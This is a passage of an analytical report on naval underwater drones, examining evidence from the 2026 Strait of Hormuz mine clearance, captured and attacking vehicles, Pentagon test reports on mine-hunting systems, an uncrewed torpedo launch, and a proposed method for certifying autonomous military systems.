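Iran said it had mined the Strait of Hormuz after the United States and Israel attacked it at the end of February 2026. The U.S. Navy was poorly placed to respond. It had recently replaced its last four minesweepers in Bahrain with three littoral combat ships, light warships that carry mine-hunting drones. The ships' mine-hunting units were not in the Gulf when the war began, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *A Brief History of U.S. Naval Mine Warfare in the Persian Gulf*. Deccan Herald's *Strait of Hormuz mines*, which carries Reuters reporting, states that two of the three ships were under maintenance in Singapore in late March. The U.S. official who disclosed this also counted four of the old minesweepers among the forces in the Middle East, which seems inconsistent with their retirement.

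The mission officially began on 11 April. U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, announced in *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) that its forces had begun "setting conditions for clearing mines" as two destroyers passed through the strait. Destroyers are not mine hunters, so the search of the seabed may not have begun that day. Gulf News' *US begins high-risk operation to reopen Hormuz, deploys mine-clearing assets* reported that Iranian officials denied any American vessel had entered the strait. CENTCOM said underwater drones would join "in the coming days" but did not identify them, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy to use underwater drones to help clear Iranian mines*.

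Israel Hayom (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal in April, listed some of the equipment: an uncrewed surface boat that tows an AQS-20 sonar, and two underwater vehicles, the Mk 18 Mod 2 Kingfish and the Knifefish. OKdiario points out that the Pentagon has not confirmed which models it used, so this list is best read as what the Navy had available.

The towed sonar reportedly scans a strip about 30 metres wide on each pass. Ships normally cross Hormuz in two one-way lanes, each about two nautical miles wide. Covering the width of one lane would take 124 passes with no overlap. For every ten kilometres of lane, the boat would have to travel 1,240 kilometres, which would take about five and a half days at five knots without a break. Several vehicles working together would divide that time, though overlapping strips, turns and second looks at suspicious objects would add to it. Dee (2026),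 in *UDT 2026*, describes a wargame which suggested that uncrewed systems could clear the strait in weeks if nobody interfered.

Iran did interfere. On 12 May Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the U.S. Navy, told Congress that full-scale mine clearing "can only be done in an uncontested environment" (Fabey, *US Navy forces must wait for 'uncontested environment' to clear mines*). Caudle said the equipment had already reached the region, but the work was "tedious and slow" and relied heavily on intelligence to narrow the search.

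Earlier, during Project Freedom, an escort operation in early May, American officials had said that they had cleared a route of mines and shown it to be safe by sending two US-flagged merchant ships through. Iran's Revolutionary Guards denied that any commercial ships had crossed in the preceding hours, according to NewsX, an Indian news outlet. Outside experts quoted in *Demining operations chart course for Strait of Hormuz opening* (Harding, 2026) said the clearance was "highly likely", but they inferred this from the ships' safe passage. One of them, the former British intelligence officer Lynette Nusbacher, thought that the Americans had used mine-hunting vehicles, "possibly autonomous".

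Two safe passages are weak evidence. If each ship had faced an even chance of setting off a mine, both would still have got through one time in four. Many modern mines can count passing ships and detonate only after the first few have gone by.

Reports of a longer, quieter operation came out in September. Israel Hayom's *Secret Navy SEAL operation in Strait of Hormuz revealed* (2026) relays a Financial Times account, based on people familiar with the mission, that small teams of divers worked from rubber boats for four months. If the four months ended when President Donald Trump announced success on 25 August, the divers started in late April, about two weeks after the official start, and were already at work when Caudle told Congress that full-scale clearing would have to wait. The two accounts are compatible, since a few boats at night are not a full-scale operation, but Congress and the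 public heard only about the larger effort, which had not begun.

### Who did the work

American accounts of how the lanes were cleared differ. In Axios' *Trump* (2026), two US officials confirmed that the Navy had cleared them. Axios reported that the Navy's underwater drones had searched the lanes systematically and located more than 100 suspected mines, and that the military had hired private companies to remove or detonate them. Two days after Trump's announcement, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, credited "Navy divers, Navy SEALs, and U.S. air power" in a video quoted by gCaptain, a shipping news site. His description of how they did it did not mention underwater drones or contractors.

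According to the Financial Times, robotic boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar, and divers could then swim to a suspected mine, attach a charge and detonate it. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) relays the same report and adds that robotic craft could also destroy mines. Contractors could have disposed of some objects and Navy divers of others. But the sources that describe disposal do not give the number of objects each group dealt with, and they tend to describe possible methods more than the disposal of any particular mine.

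The role of aircraft is even less clear. In April, just after the operation officially began, former naval officers told Reuters that the Navy uses helicopters to spot mines near the surface. Cooper's "air power" came from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, so it probably included more than mine-hunting helicopters. Aircraft may have protected the divers, or attacked boats and launchers before they could lay more mines.

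Somebody had to decide which objects were mines after the sonar search and before the explosion. Crews outside the minefield normally do this by reviewing the sonar data, as Deccan Herald confirms. Steve Prest of the British think tank RUSI told the BBC that artificial intelligence may in future analyse the data on the spot, before the drone returns to base, in a report summarised by Vesti.bg's *Невидимата война в Ормузкия проток* (2026). Mark Bock, a retired US Navy captain who works for the defence company Thales, told Bryan-Low (2026) that navies want groups of drones that can find, identify and destroy mines in one process. "That doesn't exist today," he said. His denial is fairly credible because Thales sells mine-hunting systems and would gain from claiming more.

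People therefore probably reviewed the sonar data from Hormuz, but this is an inference from how navies usually work. Neither Cooper nor the officials in the Axios report said who judged each object to be a mine or who approved its destruction.

Disposal by a diver or a robotic charge offers some reassurance, because a person has a chance to stop before the explosion. A diver who attaches a charge is close enough to notice that a "mine" is an oil drum, at least where the water is clear enough to see or the object is safe to touch. Archerfish, a robotic charge that experts named as one option, sends video to its operators through a cable. The contractors' work is harder to assess, because the public does not know what equipment they used or whether they needed a naval officer's permission to destroy each object.

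Human review after a search also depends on the drone having recorded data. Hunterbrook's *Demining Hormuz* reports earlier mine hunts in which the sonar failed to record and the crews found out only when they analysed the mission afterwards. If that had happened unnoticed in Hormuz, a strip of seabed could have been charted as searched without any data on it.

### How many mines, and how many remain

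The published counts measure different things, and press reports often run them together.

| Count | When | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 12 | March | Mines recently laid, according to Reuters' sources | Deccan Herald |
| 10 to 100 | May | Mines that Iran was thought to have laid | Harding |
| 1 | May | Confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey vessel | Stephen N R |
| About 80 | June | Mines in key shipping lanes, according to the International Maritime Organization | Stephen N R |
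| More than 100 | August | Objects that underwater drones located and people suspected to be mines | Axios |
| 80 to 150 | August | Mines laid, in an estimate that one person familiar with the US position called outdated | Hindustan Times |

The official account does not include the most important number for judging the drones, which is how many of the 100 or so suspected objects turned out to be mines rather than rocks or scrap. Cooper also did not disclose how many mines his forces had destroyed. If Iran had laid 80 mines in the lanes, for example, the search would have missed none if 80 of the objects were mines, but 30 if only 50 were. Either result would be consistent with the official account.

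Iran may also have laid fewer mines than it claimed. According to Stephen N R, analysts who spoke to the Financial Times found no clear evidence in satellite images for some of Iran's claims. Both governments had reasons to keep the number vague. Iran gained influence over shipping when owners feared mines, whether or not the mines existed, and the United States looked more successful if people believed it had removed more of them. In April, US officials told the New York Times that Iran could not locate all of the mines. In August, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that only Iran knew where they were.

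American claims about the result also differ in scope. Trump announced that the Navy had removed or detonated all mines in the strait's international waters. Cooper said only that the recognised shipping lanes were free of Iranian mines, according to the excerpt in Grabien's *Adm. Brad Cooper Announces that the U.S. Forces Have Cleared an International*. On the day of Cooper's video, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which warns merchant ships of threats in the region, said that drifting or uncharted mines remained a risk in and near those lanes. It kept its threat level at "severe" and reported that survey and clearance work was continuing, according to gCaptain.

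America's allies were also privately sceptical. Hindustan Times' *US says Iranian mines cleared from Strait of Hormuz* cites people familiar with their assessments, who said the Americans had probably made progress but had not cleared everything. Shipowners and security advisers trusted the southern route near Oman but not the rest of the strait. Their opinion deserves weight because they had ships to lose. Insurance for a typical supertanker had risen to as much as ten times its pre-war price, but missiles and drones were also hitting ships, so the increase doesn't show how much insurers feared mines.

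Maritime authorities reported no confirmed mine strikes during the conflict, according to the Financial Times. The Revolutionary Guards claimed on 31 August that a supertanker had hit two mines. Thorough clearance could explain the lack of confirmed strikes, but so could the route many ships took near Oman and traffic that was well below normal. The strait averaged about 138 transits a day in 2025. The United States said it facilitated 37 transits on 25 and 26 August 2026 combined, although other ships also crossed.

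Even a perfect search goes out of date when someone lays another mine. Binnie's *CENTCOM commander says mines cleared from Hormuz shipping lanes* reports both the later announcements and Cooper's claim to Congress in May that airstrikes had destroyed more than 90 per cent of an Iranian stock of over 8,000 mines. If the stock was close to 8,000 and the destroyed share close to 90 per cent, about 800 mines escaped the strikes, far more than anyone thinks Iran had laid. Bloomberg Government's *US Destroyed Most of Iran's Sea Mines, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) notes that Cooper did not distinguish mines already in the strait from those in storage or on vessels. On 30 August, days after the announcements, American forces struck launchers on the Iranian island of Larak that they said were about to fire mines into the water.

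By autumn, shipping had recovered to about 75 per cent of its pre-war level, according to US data in Vesti.bg. In late October Cooper said he had flown over the strait and seen dozens of merchant ships, and repeated that the main lanes were clear. The Revolutionary Guards demanded concrete proof instead of media statements, according to Republic World's *Strait of Hormuz Cleared of Iranian Sea Mines, Commercial Ships Sail Freely*. The Guards are hardly neutral, but the allies also had doubts. Publishing a chart of the searched area and a list of what divers found would resolve much of that doubt, though it would also reveal to Iran where and how well the Americans had searched.

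### The attack at Novorossiysk

On 15 December 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, announced that it had used an underwater drone called Sub Sea Baby against a Russian submarine in the Black Sea port of Novorossiysk. The SBU said the target was a Project 636.3 boat, a diesel-electric type that can launch Kalibr cruise missiles, and claimed that the explosion had critically damaged it and put it out of action. The SBU called the attack the first of its kind and published a video of a large blast at the quay.

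Russia's Black Sea Fleet denied that any ship or submarine had been damaged, and the Russian defence ministry released its own footage to support the denial. Commercial satellite images taken afterwards showed damage to the quay near the submarine's stern.

The video and satellite images together leave little doubt that a large explosion occurred near the submarine, but they do not show how badly it damaged the boat. A submarine's propeller, rudders and most of its hull sit below the waterline, where satellites cannot photograph them, and a boat can float normally at its berth while being unfit to dive. Ukraine had an obvious interest in claiming that the submarine was disabled, and Russia in denying it. A long stay in dry dock would support Ukraine's account, while a dive at sea would support Russia's.

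The SBU's announcement did not explain how the vehicle was guided, so nobody outside the operation can say how much it did on its own. A person may have controlled it for some or all of the journey, or it may have followed a plan loaded before launch. Its sensors may also have helped guide it at the end. The human's role would be quite different in each case, but video would not show which one occurred.

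People can also choose a moored submarine as a target in advance. If officers sent the vehicle to this boat, people selected the target, even if nobody could contact the vehicle afterwards. The attack is reasonable evidence that an underwater drone can carry an explosive charge into a port. Commentators who say the machine decided what to attack are going beyond what is publicly known.

### Captured vehicles

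Uncrewed vehicles are tempting to seize because no one is aboard to be taken prisoner. On 15 December 2016, a Chinese navy ship took an American glider from the South China Sea, roughly 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines. The survey ship USNS *Bowditch* was nearby and about to recover the glider. A glider is a small UUV without a propeller. It changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn that movement into slow forward travel.

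The Pentagon said the glider had been collecting unclassified data, such as the water's temperature and salinity, and that the Chinese crew had ignored radio demands to give it back. China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to protect shipping. It also objected to American surveys near China. China returned the glider five days later.

Both governments agreed that China had taken the glider but disagreed about why. The Pentagon's account of whose glider it was is more convincing, because the *Bowditch* was close by and in radio contact. China could have studied the vehicle during those five days, and the United States could not easily have known what it learned. The episode also shows that human supervision can fail to prevent a seizure. The American crew knew where the glider was and could talk to the people taking it, but could not stop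 them without a confrontation.

Iran's capture of a larger vehicle in September 2026 is better documented in that the manufacturer, Anduril, confirmed it. On 8 September the Revolutionary Guards released a video and photographs of a Dive-LD, which they said their naval forces had captured in the Strait of Hormuz that day. The next day Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, acknowledged the loss and called the vehicle a "mass-produced attritable submarine", meaning one cheap enough to lose. Binnie reports both accounts in *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*.

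CENTCOM's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, said that the vehicle was an older model that had malfunctioned more than a day before Iran captured it. On 6 September, Iran had announced an attack on an American uncrewed submarine that was trying to enter the strait, but it did not connect that announcement with the capture two days later. An attack on 6 September could have caused the malfunction and left the vehicle drifting until someone found it. The timing is equally consistent with an unrelated breakdown and an attack that missed or never happened. Photographs of a captured vehicle cannot show why it stopped working unless they show damage that can be dated.

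Neither side said how much control the Americans had over the vehicle during the delay. Hawkins's statement is consistent with their learning of the malfunction either when it happened or later. If they knew immediately, they had more than a day to recover or sink the vehicle and either failed or chose not to try. If they worked it out later because they had lost contact with the vehicle, it was on its own until then.

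Luckey said that this particular vehicle had operated in the region "for thousands of hours" over several months and had proved valuable before its capture. He could not give details. His company sells the model and was planning to raise production capacity from 12 to 200 a year, so his judgment of its value needs independent confirmation. His admission that Iran had the vehicle needs much less confirmation, because it was bad publicity.

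According to the BBC report that Vesti.bg summarises, the Pentagon said the vehicle carried no classified equipment, and analysts said operators can erase a captured drone's disks remotely. The erase command would first have to reach the vehicle. It is unclear whether a late-September claim about one of HII's REMUS 600 vehicles concerned a separate event.

### How far wartime claims can be trusted

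A wartime report can establish that a vehicle did something if at least some of the evidence comes from a source other than the side that benefits. The Dive-LD capture easily meets this test because Iran displayed the vehicle and both the U.S. military and the manufacturer admitted losing it. The glider seizure and the explosion at Novorossiysk also meet it, but the reported damage to the submarine at Novorossiysk does not. American, Iranian and commercial sources all say that ships were using the Strait of Hormuz again by autumn, but only American officials say that the lanes were completely cleared.

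Error rates cannot be calculated even for undisputed events. Working out how often the drones in Hormuz missed a mine would require knowing how many mines were in the areas they searched, which is why navies test such systems against dummy mines in known positions. Wartime running hours help little more, because the same total could come from a fairly fragile machine or an extremely reliable one. Luckey's "thousands of hours" implies at least 2,000. If the Dive-LD first broke down after 2,000 hours, and breakdowns are equally likely at any moment, then at a 95 per cent confidence level the average time between breakdowns could be anything from about 540 hours to about nine years of continuous running.

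Failures are also reported unevenly. The loss of the Dive-LD became public because Iran found the vehicle and had a reason to show it off. If it had sunk in deep water, the loss might have stayed secret. Failed attacks at Novorossiysk before the December 2025 attack, if there were any, might also have stayed secret. Public reports therefore over-represent successful attacks and losses in which an enemy recovered the vehicle. Collecting more such reports would not correct this bias, because the missing cases differ from the ones that governments announce.

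It is hardest for outsiders to learn who made each decision, because an explosion looks the same whether a person approved it a second or a day earlier. For the Hormuz clearance, the useful evidence would be the sonar images, the analysts' labels for each object, and the time someone authorised each charge. For Novorossiysk, it would be the vehicle's orders and a log of any messages to it. Military staff normally keep such records but seldom release them during a war, when the details would help an enemy hide mines or protect ships.

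## Official trials, test reports and audits

A test against dummy mines can measure the share of mines that a drone misses, which wartime reports cannot do. The value of that measurement depends on who runs the test and how closely the test range resembles the waters where the navy expects to fight.

### Demonstrations, developmental tests and operational tests

A demonstration shows that something is possible at least once. Its organisers usually choose the day, place and task, and the equipment's builders are often on hand. In September 2019 an American support ship anchored in the Chesapeake Bay recovered a Knifefish, the Navy's drone for hunting buried mines. It was the first time a ship of its type had launched and recovered an unmanned underwater vehicle, according to a photo caption in Defense Daily's *DOT&E Criticizes Knifefish Testing Environment As Too Limited*. The demonstration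 showed that the ship could handle the vehicle, but it did not test whether Knifefish finds mines.

In a developmental test, engineers measure whether equipment meets its specification and look for faults they can still fix. They may repeat a run many times, changing only the depth or the speed. Such a test can show that a sonar detects an object of a given size at a given distance, but the result applies to a machine that is still changing and is often operated by experts. Acceptance trials come later, when the customer checks that the manufacturer has supplied what the contract required. Excalibur passed a series of these trials after its launch in February 2025, according to Defence Online (2025).

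US law defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. These tests are mainly used to judge whether a system does its job in realistic use (operational effectiveness) and whether crews can keep it working in those conditions (operational suitability). The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) makes these judgements independently of the Navy offices that buy the equipment, and reports to Congress every year. An operational test is the best of the three guides to performance in war, though it covers only a sample of conditions. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) acknowledges that live testing of every combat scenario is not feasible. The office uses simulations to fill gaps and wants testers to check the simulations' predictions against physical trials.

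DOT&E now plans to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. The argument is that faults cost much less to fix early, and that realistic data from early trials would otherwise be wasted. But a manufacturer's trial in calm water, with its own engineers operating the system, could count towards the assessment of a system that young sailors will operate in bad weather. Combined testing can remain credible if the testers record who operated the equipment, where, and with how much help, and give less weight to trials run under favourable conditions.

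The office also wants to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, and notes that surveys are often the only way to do it. Surveys can show that a display is exhausting to use, but they are a poor way to find out whether operators notice the machine's mistakes, since people cannot report errors they missed.

### Knifefish on familiar seabeds

After each Knifefish search, classification software scans the sonar recordings for mine-like shapes, a step the Navy calls post-mission analysis. Developers trained the software on examples and then tuned it, which usually includes setting how closely a shape must resemble a mine before the software marks it. A lower threshold catches more mines but also marks more rocks, which takes up more of the analysts' time.

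DOT&E objected to where the Navy tested Knifefish. Defense Daily and Inside Defense both quote its finding that the testing took place "in areas and environments similar to those" where the developers had trained and tuned the classifier, so the office could not assess how Knifefish would perform in "operational environments that are new to the system". Robert Behler headed the office at the time, which dates the finding to about 2020.

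DOT&E accepted that the testing was adequate for its stated objectives. Its criticism was that these trials could not show whether Knifefish works on unfamiliar seabeds.

The seabed matters because a classifier learns the background as well as the mine. On flat sand, software can score well by marking every object with a clean acoustic shadow. With the same rule and a threshold tuned on sand, it would mark hundreds of rocks on a boulder-strewn seabed and miss a mine that had sunk so far into soft mud that it cast hardly any shadow. Knifefish uses low-frequency sonar that penetrates sediment, so it relies less on shadows, but sediments also differ in how they carry and scatter sound.

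Developers can test for this weakness by keeping whole seabeds out of the training data. If they have recordings from five ports, they could train the software on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until they have tested it on every port. Picking test images at random from all five would make the test much easier, because neighbouring images share the same ripples and rocks, and often the same dummy mines.

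### What a second search is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a channel contains ten mines and a drone has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, regardless of whether it finds the others. The chance that it finds all ten in one pass is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so it would miss at least one mine about two times in three.

A second search raises the chance of finding all ten mines from 35 to 90 per cent if it is independent of the first. The chance of missing a particular mine both times is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so each mine has a 0.99 chance of being found. If the second search misses exactly the same mines as the first, the chance of finding all ten stays at 35 per cent and the work takes twice as long.

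Real situations will usually fall between these cases. For example, half of the misses might have a lasting cause, such as a type of mud the software cannot handle, and the other half might be due to chance.

| Search | Chance of finding each mine | Chance of finding all ten | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| Two passes, independent misses | 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |
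| Two passes, half of the misses have a lasting cause | 0.95 | 58% | 0.5 |
| Two passes, identical misses | 0.90 | 35% | 1 |

In the third row, the chance of finding all ten mines cannot exceed 60 per cent, however many more passes the drone makes, because one mine in twenty is undetectable by this software.

Training and testing on similar seabeds can hide the risk that a second pass will miss the same targets as the first. If the test range has none of the mud that makes targets hard to detect, misses there will mostly be random, and a second pass will appear to fix nearly all of them. Planners might then expect to find 90 per cent of targets in a port where the true figure is much lower. Sending another vehicle with the same software would not help much. A different kind of sonar, a new angle of approach or an analyst reviewing the raw images would be more likely to catch what the first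 search missed.

The detection rate of 0.9 could also be wrong, even on a familiar seabed. If a drone found 27 of 30 dummy mines in a trial, the best estimate would be 0.9, but the true rate could be between about 0.73 and 0.98 at 95 per cent confidence. The chance of finding all ten mines in one pass would then be between 5 and 81 per cent. If unfamiliar mud cut the detection rate to 0.7, one pass would find all ten only 3 per cent of the time, and two independent passes would find them 39 per cent of the time. A published detection rate is therefore of little use without the number of dummy mines and a description of the seabed.

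### The mine-hunting package for littoral combat ships

The littoral combat ships that replaced the minesweepers in Bahrain carry the Navy's Mine Countermeasures Mission Package. A helicopter detects mines with a laser and, separately, lowers a system that destroys them. An uncrewed surface boat tows either the AQS-20C sonar or sweep gear, which sets off mines with noise and magnetism. Barracuda, the self-propelled charge, is due to be added later. Much of this equipment works on or above the surface, but the same questions apply to it as to underwater drones, because crews outside the minefield depend on machines to search inside it.

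The Navy conducted no operational tests of the package in the 2025 financial year, according to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, a chapter of the March 2026 report. DOT&E could not determine whether the package is effective because it lacked sufficient data on the two helicopter systems, which the Navy had put into service in 2016 without a full operational test. The Navy later supplied data from fleet use, but not enough to support a judgement. Both systems had low reliability before they entered service, and DOT&E could not tell whether it had improved. Nor could it tell how well the package would withstand a cyberattack.

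DOT&E's assessment in 2016 was harsher. According to its public version, quoted by Military Times (2026), the helicopter's neutraliser "cannot neutralize most of the mines in the Navy's threat scenarios". DOT&E also found that the package's mine-hunting ability was limited in anything other than benign conditions. The equipment may have improved in the ten years since, but the tests that would show whether it has are missing.

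DOT&E concluded that the sweep gear was still "not operationally suitable". The reason goes back to a 2022 report that put the system's operational availability, the share of time it is ready for use, at 29 per cent. If breakdowns were independent, a commander would need seven such systems for a 90 per cent chance of having at least one ready. But breakdowns often share a cause, such as a missing spare part or a repair that only the manufacturer can do, and then extra systems help less. According to Military Times, an earlier DOT&E report found that poor manuals limited what the ship's own maintainers could fix.

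Ethan Connell, of George Mason University's Taiwan Security Monitor, told Military Times that in clear water off southern California, the detection equipment reported both more and fewer mines than the testers had laid. He also said the lift, crane and tow hook have no backups, so a fault in any of them could stop the whole package. Preparing a mission takes about five and a half hours even when everything works. Connell writes about weaknesses in American mine warfare, and the newspaper reported his account of the tests without detection figures, so his examples are more useful for identifying risks than for measuring them.

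#### The Navy's certification

The Secretary of the Navy was much more favourable, certifying in June 2025 that the ships and their package, together with the Navy's other expeditionary mine forces, met the requirements for mine countermeasures in the Middle East. This supported retiring the old minesweepers and the MH-53E helicopters there. In the 2023 financial year, the Navy had already declared the package ready for initial use. It is working on longer communications range, greater endurance and better post-mission analysis.

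The certification rests on combining the package with expeditionary units, whose divers and small underwater drones can do some of what the package does badly. The whole force could therefore meet the requirement even if the package alone could not. Divers had a large part in clearing the Strait of Hormuz a year later, which is consistent with that reasoning. DOT&E recorded the certification without giving the evidence for it, and the Navy did not respond in time to Military Times' request for comment on the test findings.

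Retired officers have also argued on both sides. Captain Sam Howard, a former minesweeper commander, said the new approach was meant to keep sailors out of the minefield, which the old ships had to enter, but he thought the automation was not yet as effective as crewed systems. Captain Mike Sparks, another former minesweeper commander, once criticized the package but now expects it to succeed. He recalled that people had also doubted his minesweeper in the early 2000s, and that his crew had successfully used its equipment in Iraqi rivers, which it was not designed for. His experience is a good reason not to treat an untested system as a failed one. It is weaker evidence that this system works, because the earlier success involved different equipment and a crew close enough to the mines to adapt.

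The two official judgements could both be correct because they concern different questions. The Secretary decided that a combined force was good enough for one region, while DOT&E found that nobody had shown the package to be effective. The Navy is open to criticism because it could have reduced the uncertainty and chose not to. Its programme office has told DOT&E that it does not intend to carry out the cyber evaluation or the remaining evaluations of the two helicopter systems, all of which are needed to complete the initial operational test. DOT&E recommended that the Navy either update its test plan or state officially that it will stop testing. The Navy is also planning a separate certification for the Indo-Pacific, where the mines, the seabed and the enemy could be quite different.

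### Orca and what an audit can find

An audit of contracts, costs and schedules can explain why a vehicle is late, but not whether it works in the water. In *Extra Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicle* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Boeing's Orca project was at least $242 million, or 64 per cent, over its original cost estimate and at least three years late. Boeing had planned to deliver the first vehicle in December 2020 and all five by the end of 2022. GAO criticised the Navy for not requiring Boeing to show that it was ready to build the vehicles before work on them began.

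The first Orca test vehicle arrived in December 2023, three years late. In September 2026 Interia's *To pierwszy taki test*, a Polish report, still described Orca as under development. The Navy's plans to buy more are not evidence that Orca can make a long voyage unaided or lay a mine in the right place. Showing that would take repeated missions with ordinary crews in charge. The GAO's criticism is also relevant to the future orders, because a factory that struggled to build five vehicles would have to build many more.

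### Excalibur's torpedo launch

On 13 September 2026 the uncrewed underwater vehicle Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo at a British test range in north-west Scotland. Officials said neither country had launched a heavyweight torpedo from such a vehicle before. Military Times' *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (2026) quotes the US Navy as calling the launch a proof of concept that "validated the mechanical, electrical, and software integration" of the weapon with the vehicle.

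*British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) reports that the British government called the torpedo launch a "live firing", while the US Navy said the weapon was an exercise torpedo. Both descriptions can be correct, because an exercise torpedo runs like a real one but normally carries recording equipment in place of a warhead. Shephard Media's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* identifies the torpedo as a Mod 4, whereas The Maritime Executive identifies it as the newer Mod 7. This difference would matter more in a test of how well the torpedo finds targets.

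At 19 feet, the torpedo was too long for Excalibur's payload bay, so engineers hung it beneath the hull. The torpedo weighs about 3,700 pounds (1.7 tonnes), and a cylinder of its size displaces about 1.3 tonnes of sea water. When Excalibur releases it, the vehicle therefore loses at least 350 kilograms of downward pull and will tend to rise, perhaps to the surface, unless it compensates quickly.

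The electrical and software parts let the vehicle communicate with the torpedo, which typically receives instructions on where to go and how to search before the launching vessel releases it. Shephard Media reports that engineers fitted Excalibur with a management system to fire and control the Mk 48, and describes the whole trial as a three-week experiment. Officials approved the project in February 2026, according to TechRadar, so the teams made the two systems work together in seven months.

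One successful launch is weak evidence of reliability. The two navies would need 29 launches without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system works at least 90 per cent of the time. The system would need to meet that standard as a weapon in service, but not as a proof of concept.

#### Who gave the order, and at what target

The Maritime Executive reported that the torpedo was "fired remotely", which suggests that a person sent the command. Neither that report nor the ones in Military Times and Naval Today, *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026), state who gave the order or how it reached Excalibur. An operator may have ordered the launch at that moment, or started a sequence that led to a launch minutes later. Either would be much easier on a test range, with support staff nearby, than on a patrol in the Atlantic.

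The same reports mention no target. To attack a ship on its own, an armed UUV would have to detect the ship, classify it, decide that its orders allow an attack, set the torpedo and release it. The torpedo would then have to find the ship. The officials' description of the trial covers the release and the connection between vehicle and weapon, but not detection, classification or the decision to attack. The launch is therefore not evidence that Excalibur can choose a target, and officials did not claim that it can.

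British trials with crewed submarines have gone further in testing the weapon itself. Royal Navy (2024) described three days of trials in which a Vanguard-class submarine fired the latest version of Britain's Spearfish heavyweight torpedo at surface and submerged targets. In the Bahamas, HMS *Audacious* fired five Spearfish in trials that challenged the torpedo's homing, according to the Royal Navy. Even these trials tested whether the torpedo could find a target that people had already chosen.

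A trial of the vehicle's target selection would need several ships, only some of them legitimate targets, along with decoys and long periods when the right decision was to do nothing. Testers would have to count wrongful launches and correct refusals as carefully as hits. The next phase, Project CUTLASS, will use Anduril's Dive-XL to study "command and control architectures, and tactical employment scenarios", according to official wording quoted by Naval Today. This could include target selection or only how people send orders to the vehicle.

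### Certifying a system that operates itself

Somebody also has to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough to release. In a submission to the United Nations, the UK Government lists reliability among its ethical principles for military AI and cites a defence policy called "Dependable Artificial Intelligence". Engineers still need a way to demonstrate reliability, and a group from the Royal Navy and Cranfield University has proposed one. The group's lead author, Peter Spayne, is a Royal Navy weapon engineer who specialises in mine disposal, and the Navy funded the research.

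Britain's armed forces already divide safety into two parts, according to *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues. Equipment is "safe to operate" when specialists have shown that it meets the required standards. People "operate safely" when they have the right training and follow the rules. Similarly, a road user in Britain combines an inspected car with a licensed driver. On a warship, the commanding officer is responsible for bringing the crew and the equipment together. Senior officials known as duty holders decide whether to accept the remaining risks, and the most senior of them decide on the gravest.

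Existing safety checks cover equipment and crews, and an AI system fits poorly into either category. Engineers who certify hardware can check a pump or a conventional program against known requirements, but they cannot predict every response of software that has learned from data. The organisations that train sailors can judge people but not a training data set. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", which would add data specialists to the existing checks.

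Spayne and colleagues use a narrow definition of autonomy. In their terms, a fire alarm that follows a fixed table (heat and smoke together set off the sprinklers, smoke alone only sounds the alarm) is automated, however many sensors it has. An autonomous system would weigh the fire against the ship's task, the fuel nearby and the people in the compartment, and might reach a decision that wasn't in any table. By that standard, a survey drone that follows waypoints and stored responses to faults is automated, and ordinary methods can mostly deal with it. A drone whose trained classifier decides what to attack would need the third category. They interviewed twenty people from the defence ministry and industry and found that most confused automation with autonomy, which could lead a navy to demand too much evidence for a simple vehicle or too little for a complex one.

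The method starts before a navy buys anything. Staff set out what the system must do, map the people and machines it will deal with, assess the risks, and answer a series of go/no-go questions, including whether the job needs autonomy at all. Specialists check the system at several levels, from individual computations and training data to its effects on communities where it operates. A system that passes receives only interim approval for a particular environment. Full approval comes after extensive use with consistently safe results, and the authorities can withdraw it at any time. This would address the Knifefish problem, since approval for one kind of seabed would not automatically extend to another.

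The proposal itself has had little testing. When Spayne and colleagues described it in 2024, they were validating it through interviews with commanders, engineers and other specialists. Interviews can show whether experts find a method sensible and affordable, but not whether it would keep an unsafe system out of service. One suggestion is that a generative language model could help assess a vast range of scenarios, but somebody would then have to catch the omissions of this second AI system.

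The method is particularly hard to apply to underwater vehicles because it relies on operators monitoring the vehicle live and raising or lowering its autonomy. A crew that receives a few hundred bits a second from a submerged drone can do little of either. The drone could record everything for staff to review after each mission. This would work for surveys, where a navy can build up hundreds of missions at little risk, but much less well for attacks, because an armed drone may never fire in its working life. The long record of safe decisions needed for full approval would have to come mainly from exercises, simulations and occasions when the drone correctly held fire.

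Spayne and colleagues accept that some systems will never qualify. They consider it "unviable at this time" to buy systems meant to be autonomous as a rule, and would reserve autonomy for exceptional situations, such as when an operator is incapacitated. For a UUV beyond the range of its modem, however, it is normal to have no contact with an operator.

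## Accidents, fault logs and lost vehicles

Navies seldom publish how often their underwater drones break down or disappear. Research groups have been more open about their own vehicles, which they usually call autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs). Engineers at Southampton, in England, pioneered using fault logs to estimate the risk of losing one. Their early work was on Autosub, a British research vehicle. In *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, Griffiths, Millard and colleagues (2001) found that most failures were ordinary faults of complex marine equipment and few were related to the vehicle's autonomy.

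### From fault log to survival curve

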